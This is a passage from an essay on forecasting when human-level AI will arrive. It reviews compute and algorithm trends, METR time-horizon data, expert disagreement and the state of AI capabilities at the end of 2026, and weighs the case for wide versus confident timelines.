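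He also argued that people almost never predict the timing of a new technology correctly until it is about two years away, and often not even then. Two years before powered flight, some skeptics thought it was 50 years off, and the same was true of nuclear weapons.

Shulman, whose 2083 median had surprised Yudkowsky in 2013, defended the use of computing trends in the comments. Over the history of AI, computing power had grown by many orders of magnitude, while the human labor devoted to AI had grown by only a few. Shulman argued that cheaper computing also improves software, because researchers can run more experiments and find algorithms that work well at large scale. The mathematician Vanessa Kosoy replied by asking whether any sane amount of extra computing would let a 1960s-style chatbot compete with GPT-3. Another commenter, Mark Xu, suggested that each algorithm benefits from more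 computing only up to a point, and that a main effect of new algorithms is to raise that point.

Xu's account fits the years since 2021 well. Language models kept improving as developers trained them with more computation, which supports Shulman, but they also needed new training methods. The commenters also disputed Yudkowsky's use of Moravec as an example of failure. Christiano read Moravec as expecting transformative effects from AI somewhere between 2010 and 2030, with wide error bars, so the forecast has not failed yet.

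Cotra's date has held up less well than the general method, mainly because Cotra assumed that the model's inputs would grow more slowly than they did. One assumption was that better algorithms would halve the computation needed for a given result every two to three years. In 2024 Epoch AI estimated that this halving took about eight months for language models. It also found that the computation used in the largest training runs was growing by a factor of four to five each year.

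By a rough calculation, the median date would move about 20 years earlier if both of these rates continued, without any change to the assumptions about the brain. Epoch AI put the largest training run of mid-2025 at about 5 × 10²⁶ operations. Five years of algorithmic progress at the faster rate would make it worth about 10²⁹ operations on Cotra's 2020 scale, a millionth of the median requirement of 10³⁵. The effective total would then grow about thirteenfold a year and reach the requirement around the end of 2030. The calculation doesn't justify believing in 2030 specifically, because the requirement is a guess and budgets can't grow at the recent rate for long.

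### Time horizons

METR, the evaluation group, measures what AI systems accomplish without comparing them to the brain. It records how long skilled people take on a set of tasks, mostly in software, then runs AI systems on the same tasks. Systems usually succeed less often on longer tasks, so METR fits a curve relating success rate to task length. A system's 50% time horizon is the task length, in human working time, at which the curve predicts a 50% success rate.

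In March 2025 METR reported that this horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. The best system then had a 50% horizon of about an hour and an 80% horizon of about 15 minutes. By May 2026 the 80% horizon had reached 3 hours and 6 minutes. That is about 3.6 doublings in 14 months, or one every four months, although METR changed its set of tasks in the meantime. The trend is steady enough to be useful, but its pace has nearly doubled, so it is less steady than the trend in chess ratings.

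The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind Lifland and colleagues' update, starts from METR's trend. Its model extends the trend and allows for the possibility that each doubling is easier than the last. The modelers must also decide what horizon an AI would need to take over the programming at an AI company. They then estimate how much such a system would speed up the remaining research.

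MIRI has argued that no known point on a curve like this marks human-level AI, so the curve fails the second condition. But not knowing the threshold matters less when the trend is exponential. The table starts from the May 2026 figure and shows when the 80% horizon would reach three possible thresholds, counting 2,000 working hours in a year.

| Threshold | If it doubles every 4 months | If it doubles every 7 months |
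|---|---|---|
| One month of work | 2028 | 2029 |
| One year of work | 2029 | 2031 |
| A 40-year career | 2031 | 2034 |

The longest threshold is 480 times the shortest, but choosing one over the other changes the date by only three to five years. In hardware forecasts, disagreements about the brain were large enough to change the date by decades.

MIRI's argument is stronger if extending METR's trend would never lead to human-level AI. METR's tasks are mostly self-contained pieces of software work with clear criteria for success, but much human work is not self-contained and has no such criteria. A system might complete year-long programming tasks and still be poor at negotiating, or at noticing that it has the wrong goal. Chess programs far surpassed the champion's rating without becoming generally intelligent. The trend could also make forecasts too late, since AI that speeds up its own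 development could push progress ahead of the trend long before the time horizon reaches the length of a career.

### Events that could break a trend

The 2013 essay's last objection to extrapolation was that something could interrupt any trend over such a long period. Besides events such as an end to Moore's law or a change in incentives, Muehlhauser thought people might become unwilling to continue developing AI, perhaps because of safety concerns. He also thought a breakthrough in understanding the brain, human enhancement or quantum computing could speed up progress.

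The change in incentives has had by far the largest effect. In 2015 Muehlhauser wrote that this change had arguably been under way while he was writing the essay. He cited the AI researcher Stuart Russell, who had pointed out that several applications had become good enough to sell. After that, even small improvements were worth large sums, which attracted more investment. Russell thought industry had probably invested more in the previous five years than governments had since the field began.

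Those sums now look small. Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta together invested roughly $400 billion in capital projects in 2025, up from less than $250 billion in 2024, and much of the money went into AI data centers. The computation used in training has grown even more. AlexNet, the 2012 image-recognition system that helped start the deep learning boom, took about 5 × 10¹⁷ operations to train. The largest training run of mid-2025 took about a billion times as many.

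Moore's law has slowed. Chipmakers still fit more components on a chip, but each step takes longer and costs more. If computing per dollar had doubled every two years from 2012 to 2025, it would have accounted for only a factor of about 100 in that billionfold increase. Most of the rest came from higher spending. A forecaster who in 2013 correctly predicted the slowdown would probably have expected AI to come later, and would have missed the much larger effect of spending.

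It is harder to say whether researchers have run out of easy discoveries. Chess programs needed exponentially more computing to keep gaining the same number of rating points each year, as one would expect if each improvement were harder to find than the last. Improvements may be getting harder to find in AI as a whole too, with growing budgets hiding the effect. Epoch AI's estimate of algorithmic progress shows no sign of a slowdown, but researchers made that progress using rapidly growing amounts of computing for experiments.

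Society hasn't collapsed, and neuroscience, human enhancement and quantum computing have contributed little to recent advances in AI. Safety concerns are now widespread, but so far they have not stopped companies from building larger systems. Lifland and colleagues made their 2027 forecast conditional on nobody deliberately slowing progress, so they regard such a slowdown as a real possibility.

The most predictable cause of a slowdown is rising cost. If the cost of the largest training run triples every year, it will go from $1 billion to $1 trillion in a little over six years. Shortages of electricity or advanced chips could slow growth sooner. Once budgets stop growing, training computation can increase only as fast as computing gets cheaper. A tenfold increase would then take between six and seven years, compared with about 18 months at the recent pace. Better algorithms could make up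 some of the difference, particularly if AI does more of the research. Otherwise, if human-level AI has not arrived by the early 2030s, the trends that now point to an early date will give much less reason to expect it soon afterwards.

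## How the wide distribution looks in 2026

If human-level AI arrives by the early 2030s, that won't prove the 70% rule wrong. The rule limited how confident anyone could reasonably be on the evidence of 2013, and things happen that nobody had good grounds to expect. An early arrival would still reward people who had given it more probability, and the Brier score (the squared error, where lower is better) measures by how much. If one person in May 2013 had put 40% on AI before 2043, and another had exceeded the rule's limit by putting 80% on it, their scores after an early arrival would be 0.36 and 0.04.

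| Chance given to AI before 2043 | Score if it arrives | Score if it doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | 0.36 | 0.16 |
| 80% | 0.04 | 0.64 |

The bolder forecaster does better by 0.32 if AI arrives and worse by 0.48 if it doesn't. On average, the bold forecast does better only if the real chance was above 60%. We can't tell from one outcome whether it was, so the bolder forecaster could win through insight or luck.

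More than 13 of the 30 years have passed. Suppose someone using the constant-chance model started with the highest yearly chance the rule permitted, about 3.9%, and has since learned only that AI hasn't arrived. That person would now give it a 48% chance of arriving before May 2043. Anyone who gives a much higher figure today is relying on progress in AI since 2013.

### AI at the end of 2026

Armstrong and Sotala used the Riemann hypothesis as their example of a problem when nobody could predict the date of its solution. It was solved in November 2026 by a proof made with AI. The mathematics blog Matemáticas y sus fronteras (2026) reported that on 2 December Anthropic posted a five-page paper, signed by its model Claude, that settles the invariant subspace problem, a decades-old question about infinite-dimensional spaces. Anthropic stated in an October securities filing that Claude had written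 over 90% of the company's code contributions in September. According to Latent Space, a newsletter for AI engineers, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on the hardest versions of FrontierMath.

AI does less well at ordinary office work. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models on tasks that staff at Epoch AI do regularly. None met the standard Epoch expects of its employees on any task. Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65% when graded by hand, although the two roughly tie on Epoch's benchmark index. On research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and struggled to pick out the key findings.

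Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, explain why benchmark scores can be so far ahead of performance on this kind of work. Benchmark designers often compare new models with older ones rather than with people, and they favor tasks that are easy to grade. Developers sometimes also train models specifically to do well on the tests. Even on some benchmarks, models still have room to improve. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model scored 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, a test of computer use.

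Human-level AI has not arrived by the essay's standard, which is roughly the full range of intellectual work, though some informed people disagree. Latent Space reports that OpenAI's Greg Brockman said AGI was here when GPT-6 Astra launched. Mollick (2026), in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, called Fable 5.2 "almost" AGI, under a definition that requires expert-level performance at most intellectual tasks a person can do with a computer. That definition excludes dealing with other people and the physical world. Mollick notes that it also excludes most actual jobs, in which computer use is only one task among many.

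More testing won't settle this, because people who agree on what a model can do may still disagree about how much its weaknesses matter. The philosopher Toby Ord, in Forethought's *Broad Timelines*, compares AGI to a cloud on a mountainside. Hikers in the valley can see that the path goes through the cloud, but the mist thickens gradually as they climb, and nobody can say at which step they entered it. Ord thought it was already debatable in early 2026 whether AI had entered the cloud.

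In his 2015 report for Open Philanthropy, Muehlhauser proposed a stricter test for HLMI, under which a machine must match the median paid worker in 95% of occupations, after at most six months of training and at no more than 10,000 times the human's cost. He warned that by the time a machine passed in the last of these occupations, it would probably be vastly superhuman at many of the others. A system that can settle famous problems in mathematics but still falls short as a research assistant is uneven in much the way he expected.

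### Muehlhauser's later estimates

In the 2015 report, Muehlhauser wrote that we know "very little" about the timing of HLMI. He gave a 70% confidence interval of roughly 10 to 120 years, or 2025 to 2135. He called this estimate unstable and said that if he forgot it and someone asked him again, he might well say 15 to 90 years.

If Muehlhauser split the 30% outside his interval evenly between earlier and later dates, he gave HLMI about a 15% chance of arriving by late 2025. Elsewhere in the report he confidently predicted that it would not arrive within ten years. He was right, though he admitted that such lower bounds, including his own, rested mostly on gut feeling. The geometric midpoint of his interval is about 35 years, or around 2050, which is close to the estimates in expert surveys at the time.

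Muehlhauser suspected that this agreement reflected guesswork. People who have no idea when a technology will arrive may say 10 to 50 years, because anything sooner seems rash and anything later seems to need a specific obstacle. It seemed to him that the median forecast had moved back by about a year with each year that passed, as one would expect if people were guessing this way. Since about 2020 the forecast dates have moved closer instead, often by more than a year per year, so forecasters are now responding to something other than habit.

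Muehlhauser also wrote that when he argued with people about their timelines, he sometimes persuaded them on a specific point, such as how much past failures should count, but their overall estimates rarely changed. He suspected that people's estimates did not come from the reasons they gave, and acknowledged that this might be true of him too.

The next year, Muehlhauser's *What Should We Learn from Past AI Forecasts?* examined the common belief that AI researchers have always promised too much. It concluded that the hype peaked between 1956 and 1973 and that people often exaggerate it. Herbert Simon famously forecast in 1960 that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man can do, but in the same passage he expected people to keep an advantage in many jobs. A 1970 article in Life magazine quoted Marvin Minsky as promising average human intelligence in "three to eight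 years", but Minsky denied saying it, and the article is careless enough to call Alan Turing "Ronald".

Some early forecasts were too optimistic. The mathematician I. J. Good guessed in 1962 that an explosion of machine intelligence would come in 1978, and by 1970 he had moved his date for an "ultraintelligent machine" to about 1994. But after 1973 few experts seem to have discussed HLMI as a medium-term prospect, and the boom of the early 1980s was mostly about commercial programs for narrow tasks. One period of overoptimism about HLMI, followed by a long period of caution, is a weak basis for discounting every later forecast.

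### When "thousands of years" isn't uncertainty

The 2016 study also quotes John McCarthy, a founder of the field, who said in 1977 that AI needed conceptual breakthroughs and would take "five to 500 years". Aaronson's "uncertainty in the exponent" was much the same position, but in December 2023 he wrote that he had been wrong.

Aaronson partly defended his younger self by noting that Yudkowsky hadn't expected progress to come from making neural networks larger either, and seemed to think someone would discover a revolutionary key to AI. Hardly any experts foresaw that larger networks would bring such progress. In 2014, Aaronson had wondered why nobody was training a chatbot on all the text on the internet, and assumed the experts had a good reason.

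He criticized himself mainly for misplacing the burden of proof. When he said human-level AI might take thousands of years, he thought he was being as uncertain as possible. In practice, he had demanded evidence only from people who predicted dramatic change, and had accepted without evidence the guess that things would stay much the same. He thought most of the world had made the same mistake about COVID in early 2020.

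Some arithmetic supports him. If his 2009 view is read, as earlier, as belief spread evenly over the powers of ten from 10 to 10,000 years, the chance of AI within 30 years, before 2039, is about 16%. That is high for such a major event. "Thousands of years" describes only the far end of the distribution, and a listener would hardly guess that the view also allowed for AI within decades.

The replies to his post show how expertise could mislead people. Misha Belkin, a machine learning theorist, wrote that in 2010 researchers thought they understood the theory reasonably well, and that it suggested such progress was impossible with any method in sight. The physicist Mark Srednicki still defended Aaronson's original position in 2023. He said he would look for an AI that could find the "elementary" proof of the prime number theorem, given the facts the proof needs, and added that ChatGPT couldn't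 multiply. Three years later, AI had helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a far harder statement about prime numbers.

### The case for wide distributions now

Ord argues that people should have broad timelines rather than short or long ones. One reason is that smart, informed people still disagree. A forecaster with a narrow range has to assume that peers who disagree almost never see things more clearly, though they do about half the time. The other reason is that many of the people who seem most certain also have broad distributions. Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the *AI 2027* scenario, thinks AI is most likely to match top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks in 2028, but he gives only a 27% chance that it will have done so by then.

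| Forecaster | What has to arrive | Median | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | AI as good as top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks | 2030 | 80%: 2027 to after 2050 |
| Alexander | AI able to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs | 2034 | 50%: 2027 to 2045 |
| Ord | AI that could take over the world and doubles the pace of science and technology | 2038 | 80%: about 2029 to 2126 |
| Muehlhauser in 2015 | HLMI | Not given | 70%: 2025 to 2135 |

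Alexander's figures come from Astral Codex Ten's *My AI Opinions*.

Ord's argument from disagreement is good but deserves less weight because some of the disagreement is only about definitions, as it was in the surveys. Muehlhauser's experience in conversation, however, strengthens the argument. If people's stated reasons don't produce their estimates, then an expert who can out-argue the others has less justification for ignoring their estimates.

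These distributions are wide, but most of them put more probability on AI arriving within 30 years than the essay allowed. A person can now be very unsure whether AI will come in three years or in twenty and still be that confident it will come within thirty. Applied from 2026, the 70% rule would bar anyone from putting 70% or more on AI before 2056. Kokotajlo's roughly 90% within 25 years and Alexander's 75% by 2045 would both break it. Interpolating between Ord's median and the end of his range gives about 70% within 30 years, right at the limit.

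Nicholas Carlini, an AI security researcher, reached a similar position in *My Thoughts on the Future of "AI"* (2025), after having wrongly dismissed language models as toys until well after GPT-3. He wouldn't be surprised if, in three to five years, they outperformed human experts at most economically useful cognitive work, or if they improved only in ordinary ways. He asked people who believe in a fundamental limit to name it in advance, and to change their minds if a model crossed it. The last such limit he could think of was that language models can't produce new knowledge, though he found it hard to state precisely. Models crossed that limit, on any ordinary reading, with the mathematical results of 2026.

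Carlini had also built a test, *You should forecast the future of AI* (2024), that lets people check their own confidence. Half of its roughly 30 questions ask for the probability of an event, and the rest ask for a range that the reader is 90% sure contains the answer. Carlini promised to email people each January from 2026 to 2030 to remind them of their forecasts.

The ranges test overconfidence more directly. A well-calibrated person should miss one or two of the 15, and would miss five or more only about 1% of the time if the questions were independent. They aren't independent, because someone who misjudges the overall pace of AI will miss many of them together. A bad result on one set of questions is therefore weaker evidence than the 1% figure implies, but it would still be a reason to widen the next set of ranges.

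### Confident short timelines

Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, is the clearest example of confidence in an early date. In early 2025 he wrote that AI comparable to a country of geniuses would possibly exist by 2026 or 2027, and "almost certainly no later than 2030", as quoted by Forethought. That forecast is still open. Elon Musk went further the same year, predicting that AI smarter than any human at anything might arrive in 2025, and otherwise "next year for sure", according to *2025 in AI predictions*. With less than four weeks of 2026 left, Musk's forecast looks badly overconfident.

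People with short timelines have a better argument than their leaders' slogans. AI can speed up AI research without being good at everything, and faster research could then supply the missing abilities. *Q2.5 2026 timelines update uplift and revenue* (2026), from the AI Futures Project, builds this feedback into its forecasts. It gives the most weight to uplift, meaning how much AI already speeds up its own development, because the level that would mark the full automation of coding is clearer for uplift than for revenue or time horizons. Recent forecasting errors also favor short timelines. A mid-January prediction about time horizons on software tasks, discussed in Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026), already seemed clearly too conservative by early March.

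In *Do confident short timelines make sense?*, Tsvi asks what justifies expecting past successes to lead to general intelligence. Language models keep mastering new tasks, but a strong mind needs many algorithmic ideas. Evolution found those ideas through a vast search, and people have found few of them. The models did poorly on truly novel problems and needed far more data than a child does, so their progress might stop at what people have already written down.

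The post is a debate with Abram, who put about 50% on rapidly self-improving general AI by 2029. He replied that developers had already changed methods twice when the old ones fell short, first by training models on human judgments of their answers, and then by training them on problems whose answers a program can check. Each change made more capable models possible. Tsvi's side compared the search for missing abilities to whack-a-mole, because another obstacle always appears. Abram answered that researchers can keep trying, because a failed attempt to build a more capable AI usually wastes only time and money.

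At the time, Abram conceded much of Tsvi's evidence. When he asked models to prove new theorems, they produced plausible arguments that contained a basic logical error. Models have since succeeded in mathematics, which weakens Tsvi's argument. But mathematics is also the subject in which a program can most easily check an answer, so we would expect success there from Abram's second change of method. Hong's results suggest that models are improving more slowly at judging which questions matter, which no program can check.

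Abram also admitted that his median was decades away after he had been talking with Tsvi and a few years away after he had been talking with Kokotajlo. Someone whose estimate moves that much depending on whom he has talked to has a wide distribution, even if he gives a single number when asked.

### Confident long timelines

In 2013, confidence that AI would arrive late could mean expecting it to take centuries, but the people now cited as skeptics or as having long timelines give much earlier dates. Ord's example of someone with long timelines in early 2025 was Ege Erdil, a co-founder of Epoch AI, whose median for the full automation of remote work was 2045. *Situational awareness a two year scorecard* lists the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy as a skeptic because he thinks AGI is about a decade away.

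A few people remain much surer that AGI isn't near, and put its chance of arriving by the early 2030s below one in a thousand. They argue that a system that learns slowly from examples will keep failing because the world constantly produces new situations. Their favorite example is driving, which seems routine, yet self-driving cars took far longer than companies promised and still operate in limited areas with human support.

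The usual reply is that AI can make up for slow learning with speed, low cost and an enormous memory. Carlini's demand that skeptics name in advance a limit on what AI can do also applies here. Many named original mathematics, and they now need another reason to be so sure. The slow progress of self-driving cars is a reason to expect delays of a decade, but it does little to justify odds of a thousand to one. To give odds like that, someone would have to be almost never wrong about questions that have surprised nearly everybody.

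### The slow paths

Under the essay's conclusion, a forecaster could put almost 70% on AI arriving after 2113 or never. To estimate how much the evidence since then should have lowered that probability, suppose someone in 2013 gave 40% to AI before 2043, 30% to the next seventy years, and 30% to later dates or never. Suppose also that systems as capable as today's were four times as likely to exist by 2026 if AI was going to arrive before 2043 as if it was going to arrive after 2113 or never, and twice as likely if it was going to arrive in between. By Bayes' rule, the probabilities become 64%, 24% and 12%. With ratios of ten and three instead of four and two, they become about 77%, 17% and 6%.

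The ratios are guesses, and someone could argue for lower ones. Current models write software, prove theorems and do most of a research assistant's tasks passably, and they seem less likely to exist if AI is centuries away than if it is closer. A skeptic might compare programs that prove theorems to chess programs, which beat the world champion without bringing general intelligence much closer, but chess programs could only play chess.

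The remaining slow paths depend mostly on something stopping the work. Carlini's best example is the American space program, whose share of the federal budget grew about fortyfold in seven years and then halved within another five. Someone extending the trend in the mid-1960s would have expected a base on the moon. Unlike moon landings, AI has paying customers, but investors could still lose patience before the products cover the cost of ever larger training runs. Governments could also agree to halt development, or a war could destroy the factories that make advanced chips. Each of these could delay AI by decades, but a delay past 2113 would require one obstacle to last for most of a century or new ones to keep replacing it.

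Ord gives about a 10% probability to dates more than 100 years from now. The LEAP experts gave a 20% chance that there will be no agreement before 2100 that AGI exists. Figures in that range are easy to defend. Anyone who still puts half or more of their probability on dates after 2113 needs to explain specifically what AI lacks and why several generations of researchers, with AI to help them, would fail to supply it.
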